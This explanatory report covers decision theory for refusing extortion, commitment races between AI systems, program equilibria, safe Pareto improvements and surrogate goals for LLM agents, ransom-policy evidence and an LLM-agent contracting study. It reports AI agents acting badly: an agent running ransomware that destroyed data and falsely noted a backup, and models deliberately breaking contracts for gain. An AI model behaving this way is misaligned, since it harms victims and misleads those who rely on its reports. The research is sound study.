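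Many defenders of the act-by-act view could accept this, because it resembles Parfit's rational irrationality, except that a general commitment replaces the drug. As Schmied says, whether people can bind themselves this way is an empirical question. In his retelling of Bomb, the person reaches for the safe box, can't bring themselves to take it, and burns to death.

Dai objected to conceding the word "rational". He would rather look for an account on which people should always do what is rational, and he worried that the compromise would win the theory followers but cause confusion later. Schmied answered that rationality could have two parts, one for choices and one for commitments. He doesn't regard commitment theory as the final answer either, and thinks the defenders of updateless decision theory are closer to the truth.

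The compromise also has a practical drawback. A commenter on Schmied's essay pointed out that a person deciding by ordinary standards would choose to be updateless only about things they learn after making the commitment. Suppose an extorter studied a victim in March and the victim made the great commitment in April. The commitment can't have influenced the extorter's prediction, so in April the victim had no reason to extend it to that extorter. Schmied thinks such gaps hardly matter for humans, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. But this theory gives a victim who has made no commitment no reason to refuse, even though updateless choice was supposed to help that victim.

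In 2010, the philosopher Christopher Meacham discussed cohesive decision theory, which does cover this victim. Schmied summarizes it as "do as you would have bound yourself to do" and considers it the closest academic relative of functional decision theory. Schwarz places the two theories in the same family. He stresses that someone who has really bound themselves makes no decision when the time comes and merely carries out the plan. Cohesive decision theory applies to people who are still free to choose, and requires them to choose as if they had bound themselves.

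Cohesive decision theory can be stated without mentioning mathematical functions or who has modeled whom. The victim asks whether it would have bound itself to refuse, given the chance. If binding itself would have kept the extorter away, it should refuse now, and if the threat would have come regardless, it should pay. According to Schmied, the two theories otherwise recommend the same acts, provided they agree about what would have happened if the agent had been different. Cohesive decision theory therefore also recommends taking the left-hand box in Schmied's version of Bomb and, because it is a theory of rational acts, implies that this choice is rational.

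## What happens when the extorter can commit too

The case for refusing extortion depends on extorters considering how a victim will respond before they make a threat. If they don't, the victim should pay under both updateless and cohesive decision theory. This gives the extorter a reason to commit to threatening every victim without checking who will pay. A victim that learns of this commitment before settling its own policy can't prevent the threat by committing to refuse, so it does better to pay and lose 10 than to refuse and lose 50.

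The extorter can commit itself by the same means as a victim, such as a bond, an automatic program or an updateless way of choosing. Threatening everyone may be its best policy given the probabilities it started with, because victims who know about the policy will pay.

### Four combinations of policies

Suppose the extorter in the earlier case either threatens only victims it correctly expects to pay, or threatens regardless.

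| | Victim pays if threatened | Victim always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Extorter checks first | Victim −10, extorter +7 | Victim 0, extorter 0 |
| Extorter threatens regardless | Victim −10, extorter +7 | Victim −50, extorter −3 |

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither party could do better by changing only its own. Two pairs qualify here. In one, the extorter checks the victim's policy before threatening and the victim always refuses, so no threat occurs. In the other, the extorter threatens regardless and the victim pays. The worst outcome, in which both have committed, isn't an equilibrium, because either party would gain by backing down. But it can still happen if each commits without knowing that the other has, since neither can back down afterward.

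Each party's commitment helps it only if the other finds out in time. A policy of refusing deters only extorters who know about it. An extorter who commits to threatening even those who would refuse gains nothing extra unless this persuades some of them to pay.

Threatening everyone is also profitable only if more than 30 percent of victims pay. A population of firm refusers could therefore drive out extorters who do this. A lone refuser among payers can't, and it loses 50 whenever such an extorter threatens it.

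Better prediction doesn't determine who gives way. Suppose each party uses a program that runs the other's program and then picks the best reply. Neither program ever finishes, because each has to wait for the other's answer. One party has to choose without predicting the other, which lets the other respond to that choice.

### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents who choose solely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past misconduct produced their present options. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. When two of them play Chicken, in which drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each therefore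 wants to commit before the other.

An agent has lost the race if it already knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own choice, regardless of which came first by the clock. Agents would all benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each can gain by committing sooner, when it knows less. Kokotajlo thinks that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so an agent under this pressure might become updateless before working out what those commitments are. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

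In his example of a disaster, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

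These can conflict. Suppose A gets x and B gets y, where y can't exceed 10 and 2x + y can't exceed 20. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If A insists on 6.7 and B insists on 10, no agreement can satisfy both, although each asks only for what it considers fair.

Kokotajlo expects AIs to find extreme commitments easier than humans do, because an AI may only have to change its code. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

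Agents that can inspect each other's commitments may still make incompatible ones if inspection takes time. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes two AIs that may each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either has verified what the other did. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems.) The AIs could instead commit to backing down if their demands clash, but each might then worry that the other would exploit this by demanding more.

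*Boomerang*, a proposed protocol, makes commitments provisional for a fixed period. When the period ends, each party confirms or reverses its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what the others have decided. This would help only among parties that had agreed to the protocol and couldn't bind themselves outside it.

A more optimistic essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that a superintelligent AI could escape an opponent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the opponent. Days later, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now suggests only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

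A victim can also limit the damage by refusing most of the time rather than always. In the worked case, an extorter who knows that a victim gives in 29 percent of the time expects to lose 0.1 by threatening it, so it has no reason to. If an extorter threatens it anyway, this victim loses 38.4 on average, instead of the 50 it would lose by always refusing. A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* expected smart agents to solve the whole problem with such policies, which give in too rarely to make threats profitable. DiGiovanni replied that the extorter may have committed itself earlier, when it expected the victim to have a different policy.

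### Telling extortion from hard bargaining

Kokotajlo's two AIs fight because they disagree about what counts as bullying. Anyone who refuses extortion needs some way to recognize it. So far, this report has used "extortion" to mean a demand backed by harm that the extorter would have no reason to prepare if the victim were sure to refuse. A rival who says "sell me your shop or I'll open one next door" is giving a warning if the new shop would make money anyway, but is committing extortion if they would open it at a loss just to force the sale.

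But ordinary haggling can also fit the definition. Suppose a car's owner would accept 60 for it but says they will keep it unless they get 100. If they were sure the buyer would never pay more than 60, they would sell at 60, so their only reason for threatening to keep the car is to get a higher price. A buyer who refuses all such demands will insist on 60. An owner with the same rule will treat the buyer's threat to walk away as extortion and insist on the most the buyer could pay. The two won't trade, although both would have gained from almost any price in between.

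Another baseline is what the victim would have had if the two parties had never met. A seller who keeps the car leaves the buyer no worse off than this baseline, but publishing someone's private files leaves that person worse off. The baseline is less useful when people already depend on each other. Gauthier's neighbors had always shared the work on their lane, so if one stops, the other is worse off than under the usual arrangement but perhaps no worse off than if she had always lived there alone.

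The victim could also ask what each side is entitled to. A creditor who is owed 10 might threaten a lawsuit that would cost more than it recovered. The creditor would have no reason to sue someone who was sure to refuse to pay. But it is only asking for its own money, and a debtor who treated the demand as extortion would keep a loan they had promised to repay. Asking about entitlement works well here, but it helps less in a dispute over territory, where the two sides disagree about what each is entitled to.

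Extorters may also try to shift the baseline. If a victim gives in whenever the harm would have happened anyway, an extorter can gain by making sure it would, perhaps by finding a buyer for the files. The victim therefore needs to consider what the extorter would have done if it had never considered the victim's response, which is hard to establish and open to dispute.

### Programs that read each other

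Some proposals avoid a race by letting each party's commitment depend on the other's. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects. With the payoffs used for Gauthier's theory, the player who switched then gets at most 1/3 instead of 2/3, so neither has a reason to switch.

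Neither player has to commit first, because each program cooperates only if the other does. Gauthier's constrained maximizers had to rely on translucency, whereas these programs can check each other's code.

Tennenholtz also proved more generally that players can use such programs to sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure if the others were trying to hold their payoff down. In the extortion case, the victim can secure −10 by paying and the extorter can secure 0 by doing nothing. The programs can therefore sustain an outcome with no threat or one in which the extorter threatens and the victim pays, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

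The original program is also fragile, because an extra space in one copy makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that can cooperate without identical code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it is provable, each will find a proof and cooperate, which makes it true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both FairBots cooperate.

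All these programs work only if each party can read the other's program and be sure that it is the one that will run. Even with this access, no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do, and today's AI systems are mostly neural networks, whose millions of parameters mean little to a reader. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, get around this by having language models write strategies as readable code and interpret each other's. This is more practical, but a language model's reading of a program is approximate and does not prove what the program will do.

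### Sharing secrets on condition

Reading someone's program may not reveal everything that matters. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries close to war over some territory. The first country offers to divide it but doesn't know how strong the second country's army is. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it will offer too little, and a strong second country will fight.

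The second country could prevent this by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack by surprise. So the second country keeps them out and ends up at war, even though it could have proved its strength.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each country commit to disclosing its secrets only if the other has made a matching commitment, which includes not exploiting what it learns. If one country doesn't make this commitment, the other reveals nothing and plays the strategy that hurts the first country most. They prove that such commitments can support every efficient outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it could expect to be under this punishment.

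An extortion victim might similarly be willing to open its accounts to show that it can't afford the demand, but not if they would also reveal what else it owns. Conditional disclosure would help only if the extorter could bind itself not to use that information. The model also assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure and that the parties choose their commitments independently, so it doesn't cover an extorter who has already committed. DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an upper limit on what highly transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems don't have these abilities.

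### Making conflict less costly without agreeing who should win

Programs and conditional disclosure still leave the parties to agree on an outcome. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves everyone at least as well off, and someone better off, however they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who have representatives play on their behalf. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) explains that this scheme gives the representatives altered goals, so the other side needs to see how they really make decisions. The paper instead uses promises that people can check afterward by observing what happened, and that courts or concern for reputation could enforce.

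Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. The second player has an extra option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede, because swerving is always better for them. But conceding produces a higher total payoff than any other outcome, so the players may be able to make use of it.

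The players may not be able to agree on how to split the 8, because each may expect to get 5 by daring while the other swerves. So they agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and to convert the result into real actions and payments. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery between crashing and both swerving.

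| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff under the agreement is half the original one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic problem as before. If they solve it the same way, neither can end up worse off. They don't need to predict who would have won or decide who should have.

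The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is worse no matter what the other player does, and that they treat games with the same structure alike. An expected utility maximizer has no reason to dare more often under the agreement, because its possible gains have shrunk in proportion to its losses. But people could end up worse off if they dared more often because a crash now means a loss of 2 instead of 9.

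Without the option to concede, no outcome has a total above 6, so payments between the players can't produce a safe improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead bring in an outsider, who pays the players in advance for a promise. If both write "dare", they will avoid the crash but pay the outsider enough to leave themselves as badly off as if they had crashed. The outsider would then receive the 24 units of value that a crash would have destroyed, so an outsider who thinks each player will write "dare" one time in six should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the promise. The players keep this payment whatever happens, and their incentives stay the same.

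Several safe improvements may be available, and the parties may disagree about which to use. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to choose among them.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers programs that renegotiate when their demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni's agenda gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if these are incompatible, they struggle for control without the device.

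Each AI may demand more because it expects renegotiation to make conflict less harmful. Each might therefore require proof that the other would have made the same demands without renegotiation. This would require verifying both what the other's program does now and what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. The existing proofs also assume that the parties commit simultaneously. DiGiovanni says the main argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but he hasn't fully checked this.

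### Redirecting the threat

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent makes decisions for Bob. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

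In the extortion case, suppose the extorter could spend its 3 on a program that will delete a worthless file, and the victim's agent treats this deletion as a loss of 50. If the agent pays, the victim loses 10 and the extorter gains 7, as before. If it refuses, the extorter still loses 3, but the victim loses nothing, rather than the 50 it lost before. The worst outcome in the table of policies, where neither side backs down, no longer harms the victim.

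Surrogate goals don't reduce extortion, because the agent gives in as often as it would without one. That is also why extorters might accept them. A commitment never to give in leaves the extorter worse off and gives it a reason to commit first, whereas a surrogate goal doesn't change its prospects. The victim also doesn't have to decide whether a demand is extortion or hard bargaining. DiGiovanni suggests having the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about the real harm, so that extorters have a reason to threaten the surrogate instead.

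Keeping a surrogate goal is itself a commitment that is costly in the moment. Once the extorter has threatened to delete the worthless file, the victim would do best to have its agent refuse, since losing the file would do no harm. If the extorter expects this, it will go back to threatening the private files. The agent must therefore really respond to threats against the surrogate as it would to threats of the original harm, and the extorter must be able to tell that it does.

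Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a language model might give in less often if it knew the threat was harmless. In their tests, telling models to adopt a surrogate goal worked much less well than fine-tuning them or having a separate step translate the surrogate threat into an ordinary one before the model responded. They tested whether the agent behaved as intended, but not whether a threatener would trust it.

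Real threats may also have no obvious harmless equivalent. If a threat against one person would draw in a third party, or the victim could take steps to reduce the harm, it isn't clear what the surrogate should be or how the agent should respond to it.

DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about the threats its demands may provoke, so it has a reason to moderate its demands. If its owner fixes the demands first, expecting a surrogate goal to deflect any threats later, the owner has little to lose by demanding too much, and an extorter who suspects this may refuse to target the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni also warns that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval,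 even in a conflict where it can't reach anyone.

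## Whether refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnappers and hackers

A policy of refusing extortion is worthwhile only if extorters threaten refusers much less often than they threaten payers. Kidnapping is a good test because some governments have publicly refused to pay ransoms for decades while others have quietly paid them.

The American policy of making no concessions to kidnappers began almost by accident. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review published by the research organization RAND, traces it to President Nixon's answer to a reporter's question in March 1973. The group Black September was holding two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanding, among other things, the release of the man who killed Senator Robert F. Kennedy. Asked about this, Nixon said that the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard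 the news and murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official within hours.

### When a government breaks its pledge

Lapan and Sandler's 1988 model helps explain why a pledge not to pay ransoms can fail. As Sandler and Arce describe it, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely a kidnapping is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attempt one. The government learns how much it would lose by refusing to pay only after the terrorists have taken a hostage.

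Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists lose 3 by attempting a kidnapping and gain 10 if the government concedes. The government loses 10 if it concedes. If it refuses, it loses 5 for most hostages, but 50 for one potential hostage in ten, such as a senior official. It will therefore keep its pledge to refuse nine times in ten. Terrorists who seize people at random expect 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2, so they don't try. Terrorists who can reliably capture an official expect 10 − 3 = 7. To deter them, the government would have to protect officials so well that fewer than three attempts in ten succeeded.

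In the model, a no-negotiation policy works if four conditions hold. Terrorists must believe the pledge, and the government must know beforehand how much it will lose by refusing. Terrorists must gain nothing unless the government makes concessions, and security must be good enough to stop them from capturing anyone. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice.

### Concessions and later kidnappings

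The strongest statistical evidence for refusing comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The paper uses data on kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 to estimate how terrorists' past success in winning concessions affected the number of later kidnappings. Its Bayesian Poisson changepoint model treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate that can shift at dates estimated from the data.

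The study compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries whose governments reportedly make concessions, eight of them also in the EU. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' negotiating successes led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group. Over the whole period from 1978, the increase was 26 to 57 percent. An earlier paper, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), had also found that past concessions strongly encouraged kidnapping.

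Sandler put the result more bluntly in a university press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), saying that terrorists will take roughly one more hostage for each one a country frees by giving in. But he also expected Americans to remain the top target whatever their government did. The study's case for the American policy is that terrorists would otherwise have kidnapped even more Americans.

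The three groups differed less in practice than in their stated policies. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained concessions for hostages from each:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the EU | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for American hostages more often than for hostages from the conceding countries. Other governments may have made some of those concessions, and the Reagan administration made some. Even after 2001, the study compares countries whose hostages brought concessions about one time in ten with countries whose hostages brought them closer to one time in four. It therefore can't show how terrorists would treat a country that never made concessions, or one that always did.

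### Counting hostages by nationality

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The think tank used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Americans were the largest group, with 225 hostages, followed by Italians with 148, French people with 143 and Britons with 137. Jenkins reviews a 2015 study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center that also found little sign that kidnappers chose victims by nationality.

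These totals don't show how much risk each person ran. If twice as many Americans as French people were working within kidnappers' reach, the average American would have been safer, despite the higher total. Brandt and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by following each group over time. They found that kidnappings of EU citizens rose after 2006 and that kidnappings of people from the conceding countries rose after 2008. But other things change over time too. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda kidnapped a number of people in former French North Africa in the years after 2001, and that Europeans were easier targets there than Americans or Britons.

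One of Jenkins's reasons why refusal might not deter is that terrorists may not believe the stated policy. The US government has generally let families and employers pay, and other governments have made concessions to free Americans. In 2014 al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after negotiations with Qatar. Everyone involved denied that there had been a ransom, but Qatar had reportedly brokered payments for European hostages. A kidnapper could reasonably suspect that somebody would pay for an American too, in which case Americans don't have a reputation for refusing to pay.

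In some countries, criminal gangs kidnap anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorist groups. A government's refusal to pay ransoms can't prevent these kidnappings, because the gangs don't know or care where their victims come from. A hostage's nationality matters only later, when the buyer decides what to do with them.

Some terrorists want publicity more than money, or want hostages as shields against air strikes. Others make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government, and a refusal may be as useful to them as a ransom.

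RAND's research in South America in the 1970s found that all these policies failed in some way. Brazil gave in, and the number of prisoners it had to release rose from 15 for the American ambassador in 1969 to 70 for the Swiss ambassador the following year. Uruguay refused, and kidnappings continued. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas turned to companies, which eventually paid ransoms of tens of millions of dollars. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in all three countries, which Jenkins attributes mostly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible.

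Jenkins tentatively concludes that the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Brazil's experience suggests that a reputation for paying can increase the risk of being threatened. It doesn't show that the risk is low for those who refuse, and Uruguay's experience suggests that it may not be.

### What refusal costs the hostages

Great harm can follow a refusal to pay. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81 percent of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33 percent of British hostages and 25 percent of American ones.

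These figures allow a rough break-even calculation. Suppose conceding leads to 87 percent more kidnappings, the top of Brandt and colleagues' range. A country that refuses would then suffer about 53 kidnappings for every 100 in a similar country that concedes. If jihadists free a quarter of the refusing country's hostages, about 40 will not be freed. If they free 81 percent of the conceding country's hostages, 19 will not be. For the two countries to have the same number of hostages who are never freed, the refusing country would have to suffer only about a quarter as many kidnappings as the conceding one.

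The calculation probably makes refusing look worse than it is, because it attributes the whole difference in release rates to policy. Jihadists are also especially hostile to Americans. Jenkins notes that jihadist captors murdered 32 percent of their British hostages and other captors 6 percent, under the same British policy. Private ransoms may explain some of that gap. New America reports that 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in its database came after France resolved in 2010 to pay less and attempt more rescues. But some of these hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them, so the deaths don't measure the effect of refusing alone.

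The calculation also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while guerrillas in Argentina could raise that much from a single kidnapping. A government that expects a ransom to fund further attacks has a reason to refuse even after its citizen has been captured. That reason applies whether or not the government had committed to refusing, as does the aim of discouraging further demands.

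### Fewer ransoms, more attacks

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it. The figures that follow all come from companies that sell security or investigation services, and these companies count different things.

Coveware, which helps victims deal with extortion, found that 23 percent paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reported a new low among its clients in the second quarter of 2026, when only 15 percent paid after attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, showing that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 percent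 in 2022 to 28.8 percent in 2025.

The security company Sophos (2026) found no such fall. In its latest survey, 48 percent of organizations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average for the past four years. This rate is higher than the other companies' partly because it excludes attacks that failed to encrypt data. Attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those is about 27 percent of all attacks. That is near the other companies' latest figures, even without counting victims who paid only to protect stolen data. But the difference in counting doesn't explain why Chainalysis found a steep decline and Sophos didn't.

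Gangs haven't attacked less, even if fewer victims are paying. Chainalysis counted 50 percent more claimed attacks in 2025 than in 2024. Total ransomware revenue changed little, because the median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000. If 28.8 percent of victims paid that amount, a gang would take in about $17,000 per attack. Attacks that cost less than that would be profitable on average, even though most victims refused.

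Gangs might have attacked even more if victims had kept paying at the old rate, so the rise in attacks doesn't prove that refusing has no effect. Some of the increase may be boasting, because the gangs themselves report the claimed attacks. More importantly, none of these figures compares how often gangs attack known refusers with how often they attack known payers. A gang can use the overall payment rate to estimate what a typical victim will do, and so whether attacking at random is worthwhile, but p and q can't be worked out from that rate.

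Some evidence suggests that attackers choose targets for the money they expect to collect. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between cheap mass attacks on mid-sized companies and expensive, targeted attacks on large ones. The gang Akira, which specializes in mass attacks, demands smaller ransoms but gets paid more often than average. Large companies increasingly refuse to pay, yet gangs still target them, perhaps because one big payment covers the cost of many failed attacks. Mid-sized companies may also attract attacks because they are easier to break into, regardless of what they would pay.

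Terrorists have changed targets before. Argentina's guerrillas switched from government targets to companies, and Sandler and Arce note that when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists turned from hijacking planes to kidnapping people. If refusing to pay ransoms also redirects attackers to other targets, it can protect the refuser without reducing extortion overall. That would satisfy a victim concerned only with its own losses, but not a government trying to protect everyone.

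Falling payment rates also do not show that companies have learned to keep costly commitments, because victims may expect less from paying. Coveware says that victims have become more aware of what can go wrong after they pay, and that paying to suppress stolen data achieves little or nothing. In the worked case, paying 10 was certain to prevent a loss of 50. If paying prevents the loss only with probability g, a victim who pays loses 10 + 50(1 − g) on average, so paying is better only when g is above 0.2. A company that estimates g to be below 0.2 should refuse on the act-by-act view, even if it has never adopted a policy of refusing.

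### Banning payment

A law against paying ransoms is a form of external binding, like the bond in the worked case. If the law bans payments by particular organizations, extorters can also learn from it who will refuse, which they can't learn from a private resolution.

Some governments have started by restricting ransom payments by their own public bodies. North Carolina and Florida passed laws in 2021 and 2022 that forbid state and local government bodies to pay ransomware demands. In July 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban covering the public sector and operators of critical national infrastructure. Sophos found that 72 percent of state and local government organizations paid, more than in any other sector, so such bans could change behavior considerably if organizations obey them.

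Italy and Colombia both outlawed paying ransoms to kidnappers for a time, and Jenkins reports little apparent effect. He warns that a ban may make families negotiate in secret, and that prosecuting them would be difficult and, to many people, repugnant. A city council paying hackers would find it harder than a family to hide the payment, because auditors check its accounts, and prosecuting an official seems less cruel than prosecuting a hostage's parents.

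But a gang that scans the internet for vulnerable computers may not check who owns them before attacking. In that case a ban would leave q almost unchanged at first, and public bodies would suffer the harm of refusing without deterring attacks. The ban would work better against gangs that choose their victims, though they could move to private hospitals or suppliers that can still pay. Measuring the ban's effect would require tracking attacks on those organizations as well as on the ones it covers.

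### A ransom demand from an AI agent

A ransomware attack in the summer of 2026 showed how little a ransom demand can depend on the victim's response. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), from the security company Sysdig, describes what the company considered the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by a large language model, although CyberScoop reported that the AI agent didn't carry out every step. The agent broke into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. From there it attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

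The agent generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved or sent it. Clark concluded that the victim couldn't recover the records even by paying. The agent also deleted whole databases. It noted in its code that it had backed up the data, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

The attacker may not have been able to collect a ransom either. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also works and has received about 46 bitcoin. Sysdig couldn't tell whether it belonged to the attacker.

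A reputation for refusing to pay would probably not have helped this victim, because nothing in Clark's account suggests that the agent considered whether the victim would pay, and it did the damage before making the demand. Paying wouldn't have helped either, because g was zero. Under any of the theories of commitment, a victim who knew this had no reason to pay, though one who believed the note might have paid and got nothing in return.

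The same operator soon returned with a more conventional threat, which Clark (2026) describes in *JADEPUFFER evolves*. The new program targets AI models and training data, among other files. It locks each run's encryption key with a public key, so whoever holds the matching private key could in principle restore the files. In the ransom note, the operator promises payment instructions and a decryption key within 48 hours of contact. Because paying might work this time, the victim has a reason to pay and the operator has a better chance of making money.

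Clark also points out that running such an agent on stolen credentials costs an attacker almost nothing. In the worked case, each threat cost the extorter 3, so threatening people at random was profitable only if more than 30 percent of them paid. If each threat cost 0.1, just over 1 percent would need to pay. Even victims who nearly always refused would then keep receiving threats, unless extorters had some reason to check beforehand who would pay.

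## Whether AI agents keep agreements when breaking them pays

Researchers can directly test whether an AI agent keeps a commitment when it would gain by breaking it, because they can put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times and read what it wrote before acting. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) does this with ContractSim, a simulation in which language models negotiate a supply contract and then have to carry one out.

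### A contract with nobody to enforce it

In the main version, a customer with $200 buys regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The contract lasts eleven weeks, with six payment weeks alternating with five production weeks, so the customer acts first and last. In some versions, ingredient prices vary, stock spoils and orders arrive short, and only the caterer sees this. No court enforces the contract, and the parties can't talk or renegotiate after signing.

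The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. To measure performance separately, the experimenters gave them 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with programs that followed one of three rules:

- **The complier** earns as much as it can while keeping the contract, allowing at most a 5 percent chance that bad luck will make it fail.
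- **The exploiter** does whatever pays best against a complier. Here it pays nothing or delivers nothing.
- **The conditional complier** keeps the contract until it sees the other party break it, then stops paying or delivering for good.

The conditional complier resembles Gauthier's constrained maximizer, but it responds to its partner's past actions rather than its partner's disposition. When paired with a conditional complier, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games. The table also compares the models' earnings with what a conditional complier would have earned in their place.

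| Model | Broke first as customer | Earnings difference | Broke first as supplier | Earnings difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | +3.3 | 41.7% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | +12.1 | 16.1% | −8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | +22.3 | 28.9% | +5.7 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had all the goods. At that point it was in the position of Gauthier's farmer whose crops are already in, because the supplier had nothing left to withhold. A customer who never paid ended up with only its original $200, because the supplier stopped delivering. A customer who kept the contract gained about $144 from the deal, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 16 percent more.

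Some of the breaches were accidents. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and classified 94 percent of customers' first breaches as deliberate, but only 56 percent of suppliers'. When Claude Opus 5 broke a supply contract, it usually did so on purpose. In one game it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped. When Gemini broke a supply contract, it had usually meant to deliver but ran out of stock or cash. Only 28 percent of these breaches were deliberate, and they occurred in between 4 and 5 percent of its games.

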